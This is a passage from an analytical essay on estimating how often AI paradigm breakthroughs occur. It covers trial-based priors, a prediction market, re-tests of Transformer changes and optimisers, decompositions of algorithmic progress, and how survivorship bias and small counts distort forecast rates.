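He also tried three definitions of a trial: a calendar year, a 1% increase in the total years of work that researchers had put into AI, and a 1% increase in the most computation anyone had used to develop an AI system. Under the second definition, a growing field completes more trials in a year.

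| What counts as a trial | Low estimate by 2036 | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 25% |

Davidson gave the three definitions equal weight and reached a central estimate of 8%. The result depends heavily on p, the first-trial probability. With calendar years as trials, a p of about 1/300 reproduces his 4%. (Epoch AI's article gives p as 4%, but that would produce about 14% by 2036.) Setting p to 1/300 is equivalent to adding 299 imaginary years of failure to the 65 real ones, so most of the estimate comes from the prior.

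Davidson chose p by looking at how often comparable efforts had succeeded. He considered ambitious technologies that serious scientific fields were trying to build, technologies under development in 2020 that might transform society, technologies that had already transformed work, and famous mathematical conjectures. Most of these groups can include failures, because some technologies never arrive and some conjectures remain unsolved, but the technologies that had already transformed work are all successes.

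Failures also enter the formula through n, but a failed trial in this model is a year without general AI, not a method that disappointed. 2023 counts as one failure however many methods people promoted that year, and 2024 also counts as one despite the arrival of reasoning models. Davidson acknowledged that the framework ignores evidence about how close current systems are to general AI.

### A market on the paradigm after reasoning

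The three methods so far rely on an explicit formula. A prediction market instead collects the judgement of people who bet on the outcome. Manifold's *When will the next paradigm in LLMs (after reasoning) be released?* let people bet play money on half-year periods. A copy from July 2025 showed these odds.

| Period | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 10% | 10% |
| Second half of 2025 | 23% | 33% |
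| First half of 2026 | 24% | 57% |
| Second half of 2026 | 18% | 75% |
| First half of 2027 | 14% | 89% |
| Second half of 2027 | 7% | 96% |
| 2028 or later | 5% | 101%, because of rounding |

The middle of this distribution falls in spring 2026, about 20 months after OpenAI released o1-preview. So traders expected paradigms to follow each other roughly as quickly as reasoning models had followed RLHF.

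The prices are weak evidence because the market's volume was only about 1,100 units of play money, and the first half of 2025 was still priced at 10% after it had ended. The version Manifold displayed in November 2025 had nearly the same odds and no resolution, though its figures may have been older. It is unclear whether Manifold has resolved the market since then. Its closing date is in 2028.

The question's criteria are more informative than its odds. The criteria required a significant advance that was different in kind, and excluded smarter models and larger context windows. The examples given were "a near-infinite context window or an autonomous agent API", meaning an agent that other programs can call. Both closely resemble methods that people had already heralded and that fell short. By 2025, the question's rules could treat them as future breakthroughs and give no weight to the earlier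 attempts.

The criteria also leave much room for judgement. One could argue that the programming agents of late 2025 met them, which would make the market's second period correct, or that those agents are excluded because they came from better models. A window of a million tokens is clearly not near-infinite, but the question sets no minimum size. Traders may have taken failed methods into account, but they didn't have to, and the price doesn't show whether they did.

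### Greenblatt's one in ten years

In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (Redwood Research, November 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt arrived at a much lower rate of breakthroughs. Anthropic had predicted AI systems that would match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt put the chance of this by early 2027 at about 6%, mainly because it would require progress far above existing trends. A massive breakthrough could produce such progress, so he needed to estimate roughly how often those happen.

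Greenblatt estimated that breakthroughs large enough to break the trend come "more like every 10 years than every couple of years", and he limited the claim to the automation of software engineering. He didn't list the breakthroughs he had in mind. At least one reader has since cited his estimate as one major conceptual breakthrough per decade, which is both broader and more precise than what he wrote.

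The period from November 2025 to the spring of 2027 is about a year and a half. If trend-breaking breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate of one every ten years, the chance of at least one in that time is 14%. At one every two years, it is 53%. Greenblatt's 6% is consistent with even the lower rate, since the breakthrough would also have to be big enough and take effect quickly.

Greenblatt's rate and the market's could both be right, because they are rates of different events. He points out that the existing trend already includes some substantial advances, so an addition of the usual size may only keep progress on trend. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four capability measures sped up with reasoning models, which suggests that reasoning training may have pushed progress above the trend, but most entries on lists of landmarks lack such evidence.

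In a footnote, Greenblatt adds that trend-breaking advances should become rarer as the field grows, because each improvement is a smaller share of the total when thousands of researchers are producing them. He notes, though, that a few research results may be vastly more important than the rest. Alexander expects growth in the field to bring the next paradigm sooner. Both could be right if a larger field makes more discoveries but fewer that stand out from the trend.

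Greenblatt's count of breakthroughs leaves out failed methods because they don't break a trend, but they do affect the trend he compares breakthroughs with. If developers spend half their effort on methods that fail, measured progress is slower than it would otherwise have been, and extending the trend assumes that they will keep wasting effort at a similar rate. Forecasters who extend the trend therefore rely less on anyone's memory of which methods worked, but they can't use it to predict when a new method will arrive.

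### Whether past hype justifies a discount

A simpler way to allow for disappointments is to discount every new claim because AI has often been overhyped. Muehlhauser (2016) investigated this argument for Open Philanthropy by reading histories of the field and tracing famous predictions to their original sources. He was asking whether the record of past forecasts about human-level AI should change present ones.

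He found one clear period of excessive optimism about human-level AI, from 1956 to about 1973. The statistician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress by 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to around 1994. After 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they had learned from the earlier failure. A second wave of hype, in the early 1980s, mostly concerned expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to narrow problems. Some of these made money, and one that configured computer orders was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986.

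Muehlhauser also found that later writers had exaggerated the early hype. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied the quote, and the same article exaggerated the abilities of a robot, claiming it could explore the moon for months when it could barely manage straight corridors. Fellow pioneer Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within 20 years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that needed flexibility or personal contact.

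A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a more representative picture. About 27% expected human-level systems within 20 years and 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years. The largest group, 42%, expected them to take more than 50 years, so it was not overoptimistic.

Muehlhauser's findings give only limited support for a general discount. One period of failed forecasts about human-level AI is a small sample, and about 70% of the individual predictions in the collection he examined came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists in the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The story of repeated hype also depends on selective memory, since people remembered the boldest failures and forgot the cautious forecasts.

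The study doesn't give a number for discounting new claims, and using a single number would probably be a mistake. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 40, so a forecaster would have done better to quadruple his estimate than to dismiss the prediction as hype.

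## Success rates when every proposed method is counted

Several research teams have counted failures as well as successes by testing many published methods under the same conditions. Most of these methods are small changes to how developers build or train a model, because those take few enough resources that a team can test dozens.

### Changes to the Transformer

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues re-tested changes to the Transformer that researchers had proposed in the three years after it appeared. Some were as small as a new activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input. Others were whole new designs, such as the Universal Transformer, which applies one layer repeatedly instead of a stack of different layers.

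The team, mostly at Google, built each change into the same model of about 223 million weights and trained each version on the same text. They measured how well each version predicted unseen text, then trained it further and tested it on language understanding, summarising and question answering. They also tested translation from English into German, for which they trained each version separately.

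The paper gives no overall tally, but its results cover 51 variants. Fifteen predicted text better than the ordinary Transformer, and six beat it on all five measures. Those six come from only three ideas:

- gated activation functions, which multiply two computed values together
- RMS normalisation, a simpler way to keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range
- mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks

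All three are now common in large models, so the test was a good guide to what developers would adopt, although the study may have encouraged developers to adopt them.

The main weakness is that the team used the same training settings for every variant, and some variants may have needed different ones. To check, they tried 25 other configurations of the Universal Transformer. Only two improved on its first result, and neither matched the ordinary Transformer. They also asked the creators of 12 techniques to review the code, and the six who replied all confirmed it was correct.

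The choice of baseline also lowers the success rate a little. The "ordinary" Transformer in this study already included two later improvements, one of which every current implementation had adopted. Both were so well established that they were no longer candidates. Counting them as successes would raise the rate from six in 51 to eight in 53.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, ran a similar test of newer modifications at Tencent. They count 20 modifications, but one of these is the unmodified baseline. They trained models with 1.2 billion weights and compared their average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. They trained the baseline three times from different random starting points, and its score typically varied by 0.2 points.

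Six of the 19 changes seemed to help. But if all 19 had been useless, the usual 5% error rate would still have given a 62% chance of at least one false success (1 − 0.95¹⁹). Only two changes passed a stricter threshold that corrects for testing 19 changes. Training then broke down in all three attempts to use one of them, HybridNorm, in a model with 3 billion weights. The other, Softpick, raised average accuracy by 0.9 points in the smaller model.

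One success in 19 is probably too low a count, since several of the changes probably help a little. All seven promising changes that completed training in the larger model beat the baseline there, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Zhao and colleagues trained that larger baseline only once, so an unlucky run could have made all seven look good. But the run would have to have been very unlucky, because even the smallest gain is over four times the typical variation they saw in the smaller model.

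The test may also have been unfair to methods meant for much larger models. HyperConnections changes how layers pass information on, and its creators reported benefits in a model with 671 billion weights. It lowered accuracy by two points in this test, but the code used in the test supported only part of the method.

### Optimisers

An optimiser is the algorithm that sets how much each weight changes during training. Adam and its variant AdamW have been the usual choices for years, though researchers have proposed many replacements. Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2020), in *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, listed more than 100 optimisers and tested 15 popular ones, including Adam, on eight problems. In 53,760 training runs, none consistently beat Adam. Rankings changed from one problem to the next, and trying several optimisers with their default settings worked about as well as tuning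 a single one. The problems were small and none involved a Transformer, so the study is weak evidence about training language models.

Later papers claimed large gains on language models, often saying that a new optimiser trained them twice as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues suspected that the comparisons were unfair. Many of the papers had used the same AdamW settings, taken from GPT-3. When the team changed one of those settings, the learning rate, AdamW became up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights. A new optimiser could therefore seem to double training speed without being any better than a well-tuned AdamW.

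The team tuned AdamW and ten rivals separately, on models with up to 1.2 billion weights, and measured

speedup = training text AdamW needs to reach a given loss ÷ training text the rival needs

Seven of the ten alternative optimizers were generally faster than AdamW, but none by a factor of more than about 1.4. SOAP came closest to its claimed speedup, which was 1.4. Its creators had tuned AdamW properly in their own paper. The claimed speedup for four others was a factor of two.

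The advantage also shrank as models grew. At 1.2 billion weights the best rivals were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW, and the models they produced did no better on benchmarks. From this trend, Wen and colleagues predicted that Muon, one of the best rivals, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights, though they did not train a model of that size.

Other researchers dispute that the gains shrink. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that Muon, SOAP and a third optimiser stayed about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights when their settings were adjusted correctly for each model size. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) reports an advantage for Muon of 1.4 to 1.7 times across most lengths of training. The makers of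 Kimi K2, a large language model, trained it with a version of Muon.

Results on other kinds of model are mixed. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) compared seven optimisers on models that generate data by gradually removing noise. A carefully tuned AdamW was a good default, although Muon and two others each beat it on at least one task. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) describes another recent benchmark in which Muon was the most consistent top performer. So Muon and SOAP are probably real improvements, but smaller than the early claims for Muon suggested.

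### Random search against architecture search

Neural architecture search uses a program to design neural networks, which experts usually design by hand. It attracted a lot of research and marketing in the late 2010s, and the first versions used thousands of days of processor time to find one design. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) asked how much of its success came from clever searching. Their simplest alternative picked designs at random, trained each one briefly and dropped the weak ones early.

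Simple random search did about as well as ENAS, a leading search method. On a standard image-recognition test, random search had an error rate of 2.85% and ENAS had 2.89%. On a text-prediction test, where lower scores are better, random search scored 56.4 and ENAS 56.3. DARTS, another leading method, beat simple random search. But a second random method, which saved time by letting all candidate designs share one set of weights, set a record on the text test and came close to DARTS on images.

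Two small benchmarks are not much evidence. Random search also benefited from the DARTS team's expertise, because it chose from the same building blocks the team had put together, and well-chosen blocks may yield few bad designs. The results therefore cast doubt on the search procedures more than on the designs they found. Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 recent papers on the subject and found that none gave enough information to reproduce its results exactly.

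Designs found by architecture search have had modest results in later re-tests. The Evolved Transformer, one such design, was among the 51 variants that Narang and colleagues tested. It predicted text slightly worse than the ordinary Transformer and did much worse at summarising, though it scored two points higher on language understanding. Zhao and colleagues tested an activation function from Primer, a later search project, and it gained half a point, which was too little to pass their stricter threshold. Prompt search also did worse on several models than a phrase people already used.

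### The standard decides the rate

The same tests give very different success rates depending on what counts as a success.

| Study | Standard | Methods that met it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narang and colleagues | Predicts text better than the baseline | 15 of 51 | 29% |
| Narang and colleagues | Better on all five measures | 6 of 51 | 12% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Apparent gain in accuracy | 6 of 19 | 32% |
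| Zhao and colleagues | Gain passes the stricter threshold | 2 of 19 | 11% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Also trains in the larger model | 1 of 19 | 5% |
| Schmidt and colleagues | Consistently better than Adam | 0 of 14 | 0% |
| Wen and colleagues | Generally faster than AdamW | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| Wen and colleagues | Twice as fast as AdamW | 0 of 10 | 0% |

The rates also depend on how the methods were chosen. Schmidt and colleagues chose optimisers for their popularity, and Zhao and colleagues chose changes to cover different parts of the Transformer, so neither list is a random sample of everything researchers proposed. All of the studies omit methods that failed before publication, so the rates apply only to published methods.

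### A few methods account for most of the gain

A success rate counts every success equally, but some are worth far more than others. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms reduced the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

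In experiments that compared small models trained with and without well-known improvements, most of the improvements gave less than a factor of two, and together they gave less than a factor of ten. The gains also overlapped. In one comparison, multiplying the separate effects, including that of the Transformer, predicted a factor of 21.7, but combining the improvements gave 7.9.

Two changes mattered much more in large models. The first was replacing the LSTM, an older network design for sequences, with the Transformer. The second was Chinchilla scaling, based on a 2022 finding that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. Earlier advice had been to use most of any extra computation for a bigger model and relatively little for more text.

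By extrapolating to the amount of computation that notable models typically used in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360 times. The Transformer contributed a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction a factor of 3.7. Because the gains multiply, their shares have to be worked out with logarithms:

(ln 352 + ln 3.7) / ln 3,360 ≈ 0.88

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the gain on this scale, and the Transformer alone accounts for 72%. Everything else in the calculation contributes a combined factor of about 2.6.

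The Transformer's share is so large because its advantage grows with the amount of computation. Let C be the computation used in training. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as aC^(−α) for an LSTM and as bC^(−β) for a Transformer. If the Transformer needs only C/f to match an LSTM trained with C, setting the two losses equal gives

f = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

When β is larger than α, the gain f rises with computation C. If α/β were 0.8, each tenfold increase in computation would multiply the gain by about 1.6, and a 100,000-fold increase would multiply it by ten. In the team's experiments, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one.

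This makes it difficult to say when progress happened. If a developer adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then only built bigger models, its algorithms would seem to improve every year when compared with the LSTM, but not when compared with the 2018 Transformer.

These results depend on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the scaling experiments had about 29 million weights, and Epoch AI objects in its newsletter that the study projects its results across five orders of magnitude of compute. The 3,360-fold gain is also well short of 22,000-fold, and the experiments do not test better training data.

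Data may be a large omission. The Epoch AI review argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data, including text written by stronger models to train weaker ones. It notes that the Transformer's growing advantage can't explain why models improved over the past year without much growth in training computation. Its guess is that training becomes about ten times more efficient each year, with a plausible range of two to 50 times.

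Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, sorts advances in language models into five categories in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026. The first is changes to the core learning algorithm, which he thinks have contributed less than a factor of ten since the Transformer. The others are methods that make long context windows practical, engineering that makes better use of particular hardware, better data, and changes such as RLHF and reasoning training that are hard to express as efficiency. Byrnes says he is not remotely an expert, and he takes much of the first category from Gundlach and colleagues, so his agreement with them is not independent support.

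He checks his account against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 at about 1/600th of the cost. He roughly attributes a factor of six to cheaper hardware, five to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to engineering and eight to better data. He chose these numbers to multiply to 600, so they don't confirm anything, but they show how including data can change the answer. Data is the largest factor here, and no single invention dominates.

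The evidence for concentration is therefore stronger for network design than for progress as a whole. It also leaves out two of the remembered landmarks, RLHF and reasoning training, because the study by Gundlach and colleagues covers only pre-training.

### From small changes to heralded methods

A rate such as 12% from these studies could be too high or too low to use in a forecast as the success rate for heralded methods. A change to the Transformer can succeed in these tests by raising accuracy by one point, while a heralded method has to bring a large gain, which should make success rarer. But a method that attracts bold public predictions may have stronger early evidence than a typical published change, which should make success more common. These studies don't show which effect is larger.

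The common tests also often miss the most valuable methods. The Transformer is the baseline in the studies by Narang and Zhao, so it can't appear among their successes. The Chinchilla correction makes little difference in small models, so a small test would probably have rejected it. Small tests may overrate optimisers, however, if Wen and colleagues are right that the advantage of optimisers shrinks as models grow.

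A re-test also measures how well a method works only at one time and with one set of components. Agent loops did badly with GPT-4 and much better with later models, so a single test in 2023 would have recorded only the failure.

A list made before the outcomes were known would be a better source. *MIT Technology Review* has published lists of ten breakthrough technologies for years, and had named 250 by 2026. Duarte wrote an article that year about entries that failed, but nobody seems to have published a success rate for all 250.

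Scoring a random sample of the 250 entries would be enough for a useful estimate. If 30% of a sample of 50 had succeeded, the standard error would be √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points. It would be harder to decide what the magazine had predicted for each technology and by when. The list also includes medicine, energy and other fields, so even a careful score would mostly measure how often technologies in general live up to their promise, with new AI methods making up only a small part of it.

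## Whether forgetting the failures inflates the expected rate

Forgetting failed methods raises the apparent hit rate, but doesn't by itself raise the addition rate. In an invented example, researchers herald 20 methods over eight years, and four become paradigm additions. Years later, people remember all four successes but only four of the 16 failures.

| | Full record | What people remember |
|---|---|---|
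| Heralded methods | 20 | 8 |
| Additions | 4 | 4 |
| Hit rate | 20% | 50% |
| Heralded methods a year | 2.5 | 1 |
| Additions a year | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The addition rate stays the same because the number of heralded methods cancels out:

(heralded methods ÷ years) × (additions ÷ heralded methods) = additions ÷ years

A forecaster who takes both the number of candidates per year and the hit rate from the same list will get 0.5 additions a year, however many failures the list omits. The error comes from taking them from different lists. For example, a forecaster might count 2.5 new candidates a year in current news, where none have been forgotten yet, and multiply that by the remembered hit rate of 50%. The result is 1.25 additions a year, two and a half times the true rate, which raises the apparent chance of at least one addition in the coming year from 39% to 71%.

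It is easy to leave out past failures when estimating the hit rate, the share of candidates that become breakthroughs, because all of this year's candidates are known but most of the old ones have been forgotten. Lindy's law, the Median Group's count and Laplace's rule avoid this mistake because they don't use a hit rate.

Forgetting failures causes larger errors when people judge particular methods. Someone who hears a bold claim about a new kind of memory might give it a 50% chance of working when the record supports 20%. The same error applies to the proposals that Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, expects companies to try if language models stop improving. If companies had time to try five, each with an independent 20% chance, there would be a 67% chance that at least one would work. Someone who remembered a 50% success rate would put that chance at 97%.

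### Missing companies and missing funds

Jerker Denrell, a researcher on organisations, described the general problem in *Vicarious Learning, Under-Sampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Managers learn by watching other companies, but they can watch only the survivors, and business books concentrate on the most successful of those. Krakovsky (2004), writing for Stanford's business school, traces the idea to a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker praised the founders for persisting after early failures and winning support from sceptics. Denrell thought that a person would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly.

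Denrell showed that risky practices can look good among survivors even if they make no difference on average. Suppose 100 cautious companies each earn 5% a year. Another 100 take large risks, and half earn 25% while the other half lose 15%, so their average is also 5%. If the companies that lost money close, the remaining risk-takers earn 25%, and anyone who studies only existing companies will conclude that taking large risks raises earnings from 5% to 25%.

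His paper adds that concentrating resources on one thing will look better than spreading them, for much the same reason. Histories of AI probably have this bias, because companies that put most of their money into a method that worked are famous, while those that chose a method that failed have closed or moved on to something else. This bias affects beliefs about how to succeed more than beliefs about how often anyone succeeds.

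Researchers can directly measure the effect of forgetting failures in mutual funds, because they have recovered the records of funds that closed. Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, studied 2,071 American share funds between 1962 and 1995, of which 725 had disappeared by the end of the period. The funds that disappeared had performed about 4% a year worse than the survivors. The researchers compared each fund with others that had the same investment objective, and calculated how much the average return rose when a sample included only funds that survived to the end of the sample period.

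| Length of sample | Average return, survivors only | Average return, all funds | Bias per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.31% | 0.24% | 0.07% |
| 5 years | 0.59% | 0.21% | 0.37% |
| 10 years | 0.78% | 0.12% | 0.66% |
| 20 years | 1.02% | 0.08% | 0.94% |
| 34 years | 1.30% | 0.24% | 1.06% |

The bias grows with the length of the sample because funds tend to close after several bad years, not after one. A longer sample is therefore missing more of the closed funds, along with their worst results. The bias levels off at around 1% a year after about 15 years.

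Other estimates are similar in size. *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, an earlier working paper by Carhart (1997), cites figures of 0.2%, 0.8% and 1.4% a year from previous research. *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?*, a study by the asset manager Dimensional, puts the bias in the median fund's performance at 0.6% for 1991 to 2020.

A percentage point a year may seem little when a third of the funds are missing. The size of the bias follows from a simple formula:

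bias = share missing × (average of those remembered − average of those missing)

Among the funds, 35% were missing and the gap was about 4.3 points a year, so the bias is about 1.5 points a year. The bias in the table is smaller, partly because a fund that closed early counts in fewer of the yearly averages. Among the 20 invented methods, 60% are missing, and the hit rate is 50% for the remembered ones and zero for the forgotten ones, so the bias is 0.6 × 50, or 30 points. Forgetting can distort a hit rate far more than it distorts fund returns, because a failed method counts as zero, while a closed fund usually did only somewhat worse than average.

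Average return per fund corresponds to the hit rate, because both divide by the number of candidates. A researcher counting how many outstanding funds appeared per decade could delete every bad fund from the database without changing the count.

Survivorship bias can also make failure look less permanent than it is. Carhart and colleagues found that funds' performance seemed less consistent from one period to the next when they looked only at survivors. A fund that keeps doing badly is likely to close, so the poor performers left in the sample are disproportionately those that recovered. People may misjudge failed AI methods in the same way. Agent loops are a familiar example of a method that failed and later recovered, but people have little reason to mention methods that never did.

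### Starting the clock at a success

The addition rate has its own sources of error, and some inflate it. One is starting the count in the year of an addition, which guarantees that the count includes at least one. Alexander's list has three entries from 2017 onwards: the Transformer, RLHF and reasoning models. Counting from 2017 to 2026 gives three additions in nine years, or one every three years. Leaving out the Transformer, whose appearance set the start date, gives two in nine years, or one every four and a half.

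Counting the event that starts the period adds 1/T to the rate, where T is the length of the period in years. This adds 0.11 a year for a nine-year period, but only 0.02 for the 59 years since the multi-layer perceptron of 1967. For very short periods, the rate depends on whether the starting event is counted. A count that starts with reasoning models in 2024 gives one addition in two years if they are included and none if they are not.

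Choosing the period for reasons unrelated to AI avoids this. The ten years from 2016 through 2025 contain three of Alexander's entries, a rate of 0.3 a year. This is close to the estimate that included the Transformer, so in this case the correction may affect the result less than the small number of events does.

### Deciding afterwards what counts

Alexander treats chain of thought and reasoning training as a single entry dated 2024. Someone who listed chain-of-thought prompting separately under 2022, and also separated instruction tuning from RLHF, would count four additions after the Transformer instead of two, a rate of 0.44 a year. Someone who merged RLHF and reasoning training, because both use reinforcement learning after pre-training, would count one, a rate of 0.11. The same history can therefore produce rates that differ by a factor of four.

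Splitting advances into smaller ones doesn't distort a forecast that uses equally small units. A rate of 0.44 a year is a reasonable basis for predicting the next advance about as big as instruction tuning. The rate is inflated if a forecaster counts small advances and then expects each future one to be as important as the Transformer.

Knowing the outcome also changes how people describe the same behaviour. Denrell told Krakovsky that people tend to call a decision visionary if it turned out well and reckless if it turned out badly. Similarly, whether people remember a method as a new paradigm or a prompting trick may depend largely on how it turned out.

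### Choosing AI because it succeeded

People study the rate of breakthroughs in AI because AI has recently had several. Choosing a field for that reason can make the estimated rate too high, even if the counting is perfect.

If 20 research fields each have a true rate of 0.2 additions a year, a typical field will have one or two over eight years. But there is about an 80% chance that at least one field will have four or more by luck, an apparent rate of at least 0.5 a year. Journalists and investors will notice that field, and anyone who extrapolates from its record will expect breakthroughs at two and a half times the true rate or more.

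Carhart and colleagues mention a similar problem with national stock markets. Researchers who compare returns across countries may have no data for markets that failed, so their comparisons can mislead in the same way as comparisons of surviving funds.

The example of 20 fields overstates the problem for AI, since real fields don't all have the same underlying rate. AI has had extraordinary growth in money, researchers and computing power, any of which could have raised its true rate. Selection is a reason to expect somewhat fewer additions than the recent record suggests, but nobody knows how many fewer.

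### What four events can show

If additions arrive at random at a constant rate, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* gives exact 95% limits of 1.09 and 10.24 for a count of four. A true average of 1.09 would produce four or more events only 2.5% of the time, and a true average of 10.24 would produce four or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Dividing the limits by eight years gives rates of 0.14 and 1.28 additions a year.

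| Record | Simple estimate per year | 95% interval per year | Chance of another within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in 8 years (invented) | 0.50 | 0.14 to 1.28 | 34% to 98% |
| 3 in 9 years (with the Transformer) | 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.97 | 19% to 95% |
| 2 in 9 years (without it) | 0.22 | 0.03 to 0.80 | 8% to 91% |

The inflated rate of 1.25 falls just inside the interval for the invented record, so even a forecaster with a perfect memory couldn't rule it out from those four events alone. A short quiet period is also weak evidence. The upper limit for zero events is 3.69, so two years without an addition are compatible with any rate up to 1.8 a year.

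More data would help slowly, because the relative uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of additions. Halving it would take about 16 additions instead of four. At 0.5 a year, that means 32 years of records, and the rate in AI is very unlikely to stay constant for that long.

### Remembering successes as larger than they were

Forecasters usually care about how much progress to expect, which depends on two things:

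expected gain per year = additions per year × average gain per addition

Even someone who counts the successes and failures correctly will overestimate progress if they exaggerate the size of each success. People are more likely to remember o1's gains in competition mathematics than its much smaller gains on general academic questions. Someone who treats the larger gains as typical will expect too much from the next method on most kinds of work.

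The Transformer is a more complicated case because its advantage grew as developers used more computation. The factor of 352 that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for 2023 may be right, but it is a poor predictor of a new method's first-year gain.

Exaggeration can also raise the count, since a borderline method is more likely to pass the threshold if people remember its gains as larger than they were.

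### Reasons the count may be too low

Some additions take years to recognise. On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that AI's next big thing would be generally accepted as such no earlier than 2023, and that someone had already written the key paper. Both came true. The Transformer paper had appeared in June 2017, and language models gained that acceptance in 2023. But in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) admits that he had no idea in 2018 that it would be language models, and says he was lucky on the date. At one point he guessed neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. A list of additions compiled in January 2018 would very likely have left out the Transformer.

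Counts for recent years therefore tend to be too low. Suppose the true rate is 0.5 a year and recognition always takes two years. A count over the past eight years will include only the additions from the first six, three on average, and dividing by eight gives a rate of 0.375. Dividing by six would correct the error, but real delays vary, and nobody knows the delay for an addition that hasn't yet been recognised.

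Companies may be using other additions that they haven't published. A laboratory has a reason to keep a valuable method secret, and outsiders may see only that its models have improved. Secrecy hides failures too, so the published hit rate could be too high or too low, but any hidden success makes the published addition rate too low.

A forecaster who writes off a method when its first deadline passes will miss late successes, which also lowers the count. The fairest approach is to score the claim and the method separately. The claim that agent loops would do amazing things within a year or so was wrong, and programmers' heavy use of agents from late 2025 doesn't make it right. If agents meet the definition of an addition, they should count towards the addition rate in the year they succeeded, unless that would count the gains from better models twice.

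In the invented example, suppose two of the 16 failures succeed in the ninth and tenth years. The hit rate by the deadline is still 20%, but the eventual hit rate is 30%, or six in 20. If there are no other additions, the addition rate over the ten years is 0.6 a year. All three numbers are correct, so forecasters have to say which one they are using.

These errors partly offset the ones that inflate the rate, but there is no reason to expect the two sets to cancel out. Slow recognition mainly affects the last few years, while starting the measured period at a success matters whenever that period is short. The size of the unpublished part is unknown.

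### Many failures and a steady rate

Gwern argues in *Technology Forecasting* that it is often a mistake to conclude from a long list of disappointments that a field has stalled, because a goal is out of reach only if every path to it fails. Edison tried hundreds of light bulb variants that failed, but he needed only one filament that worked. The Manhattan Project pursued several ways of producing bomb material at the same time, since each was doubtful but only one had to work. Critics of the early aviators were right that the machines would never fly like birds, but that didn't show that people couldn't fly.

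If n candidates are independent and each has probability p of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 20 candidates at 5% each, that is 64%, even though on average 19 of the 20 will fail.

By the same arithmetic, failures can multiply while the rate of additions stays constant. If a growing field heralds 7.5 methods a year instead of 2.5, and the hit rate drops from 20% to about 7%, there will still be one addition every two years, but failures will rise from two a year to seven. Someone who follows the news will then see many more disappointments. This pattern would result if, as Alexander believes, more researchers roughly make up for discoveries getting harder.

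Gwern accepts that the argument fails when every approach faces the same obstacle. The essay contrasts two ways of producing a human genome with chosen traits. The first repeatedly turns stem cells into eggs and sperm and back. It probably has only one workable procedure, so the approach fails if that procedure does. The second assembles DNA from scratch, which chemists could do in several ways.

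A shared obstacle lowers the chance that at least one candidate works, even if each looks just as promising. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a single problem defeats all 20 candidates, and otherwise each has a 10% chance of working. Each candidate's overall chance is still 5%, but the chance that at least one works is 44%, down from 64% if they were independent. The agent programs of 2023 had something like this problem, since they all depended on models that were still too weak.

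The essay's historical examples are mostly successes, so they are weak evidence about how often parallel attempts succeed. The probability argument doesn't depend on them. It shows that many failures are compatible with a steady addition rate, but it can't show whether the rate in AI has been steady, or what it is.

### Keeping score in advance

A forecaster who wants a better estimate can follow Brooks's example. He labeled each of his 2018 predictions "no earlier than" or "by" a certain year, or "not in my lifetime", which he defined as not before 2050. Every January he adds what has happened, without changing the original text, and rates each date that has passed as accurate, too optimistic or too pessimistic, which he has promised to keep doing until 2050. After eight years he thinks he was a little too optimistic overall, although many readers had thought him very pessimistic.

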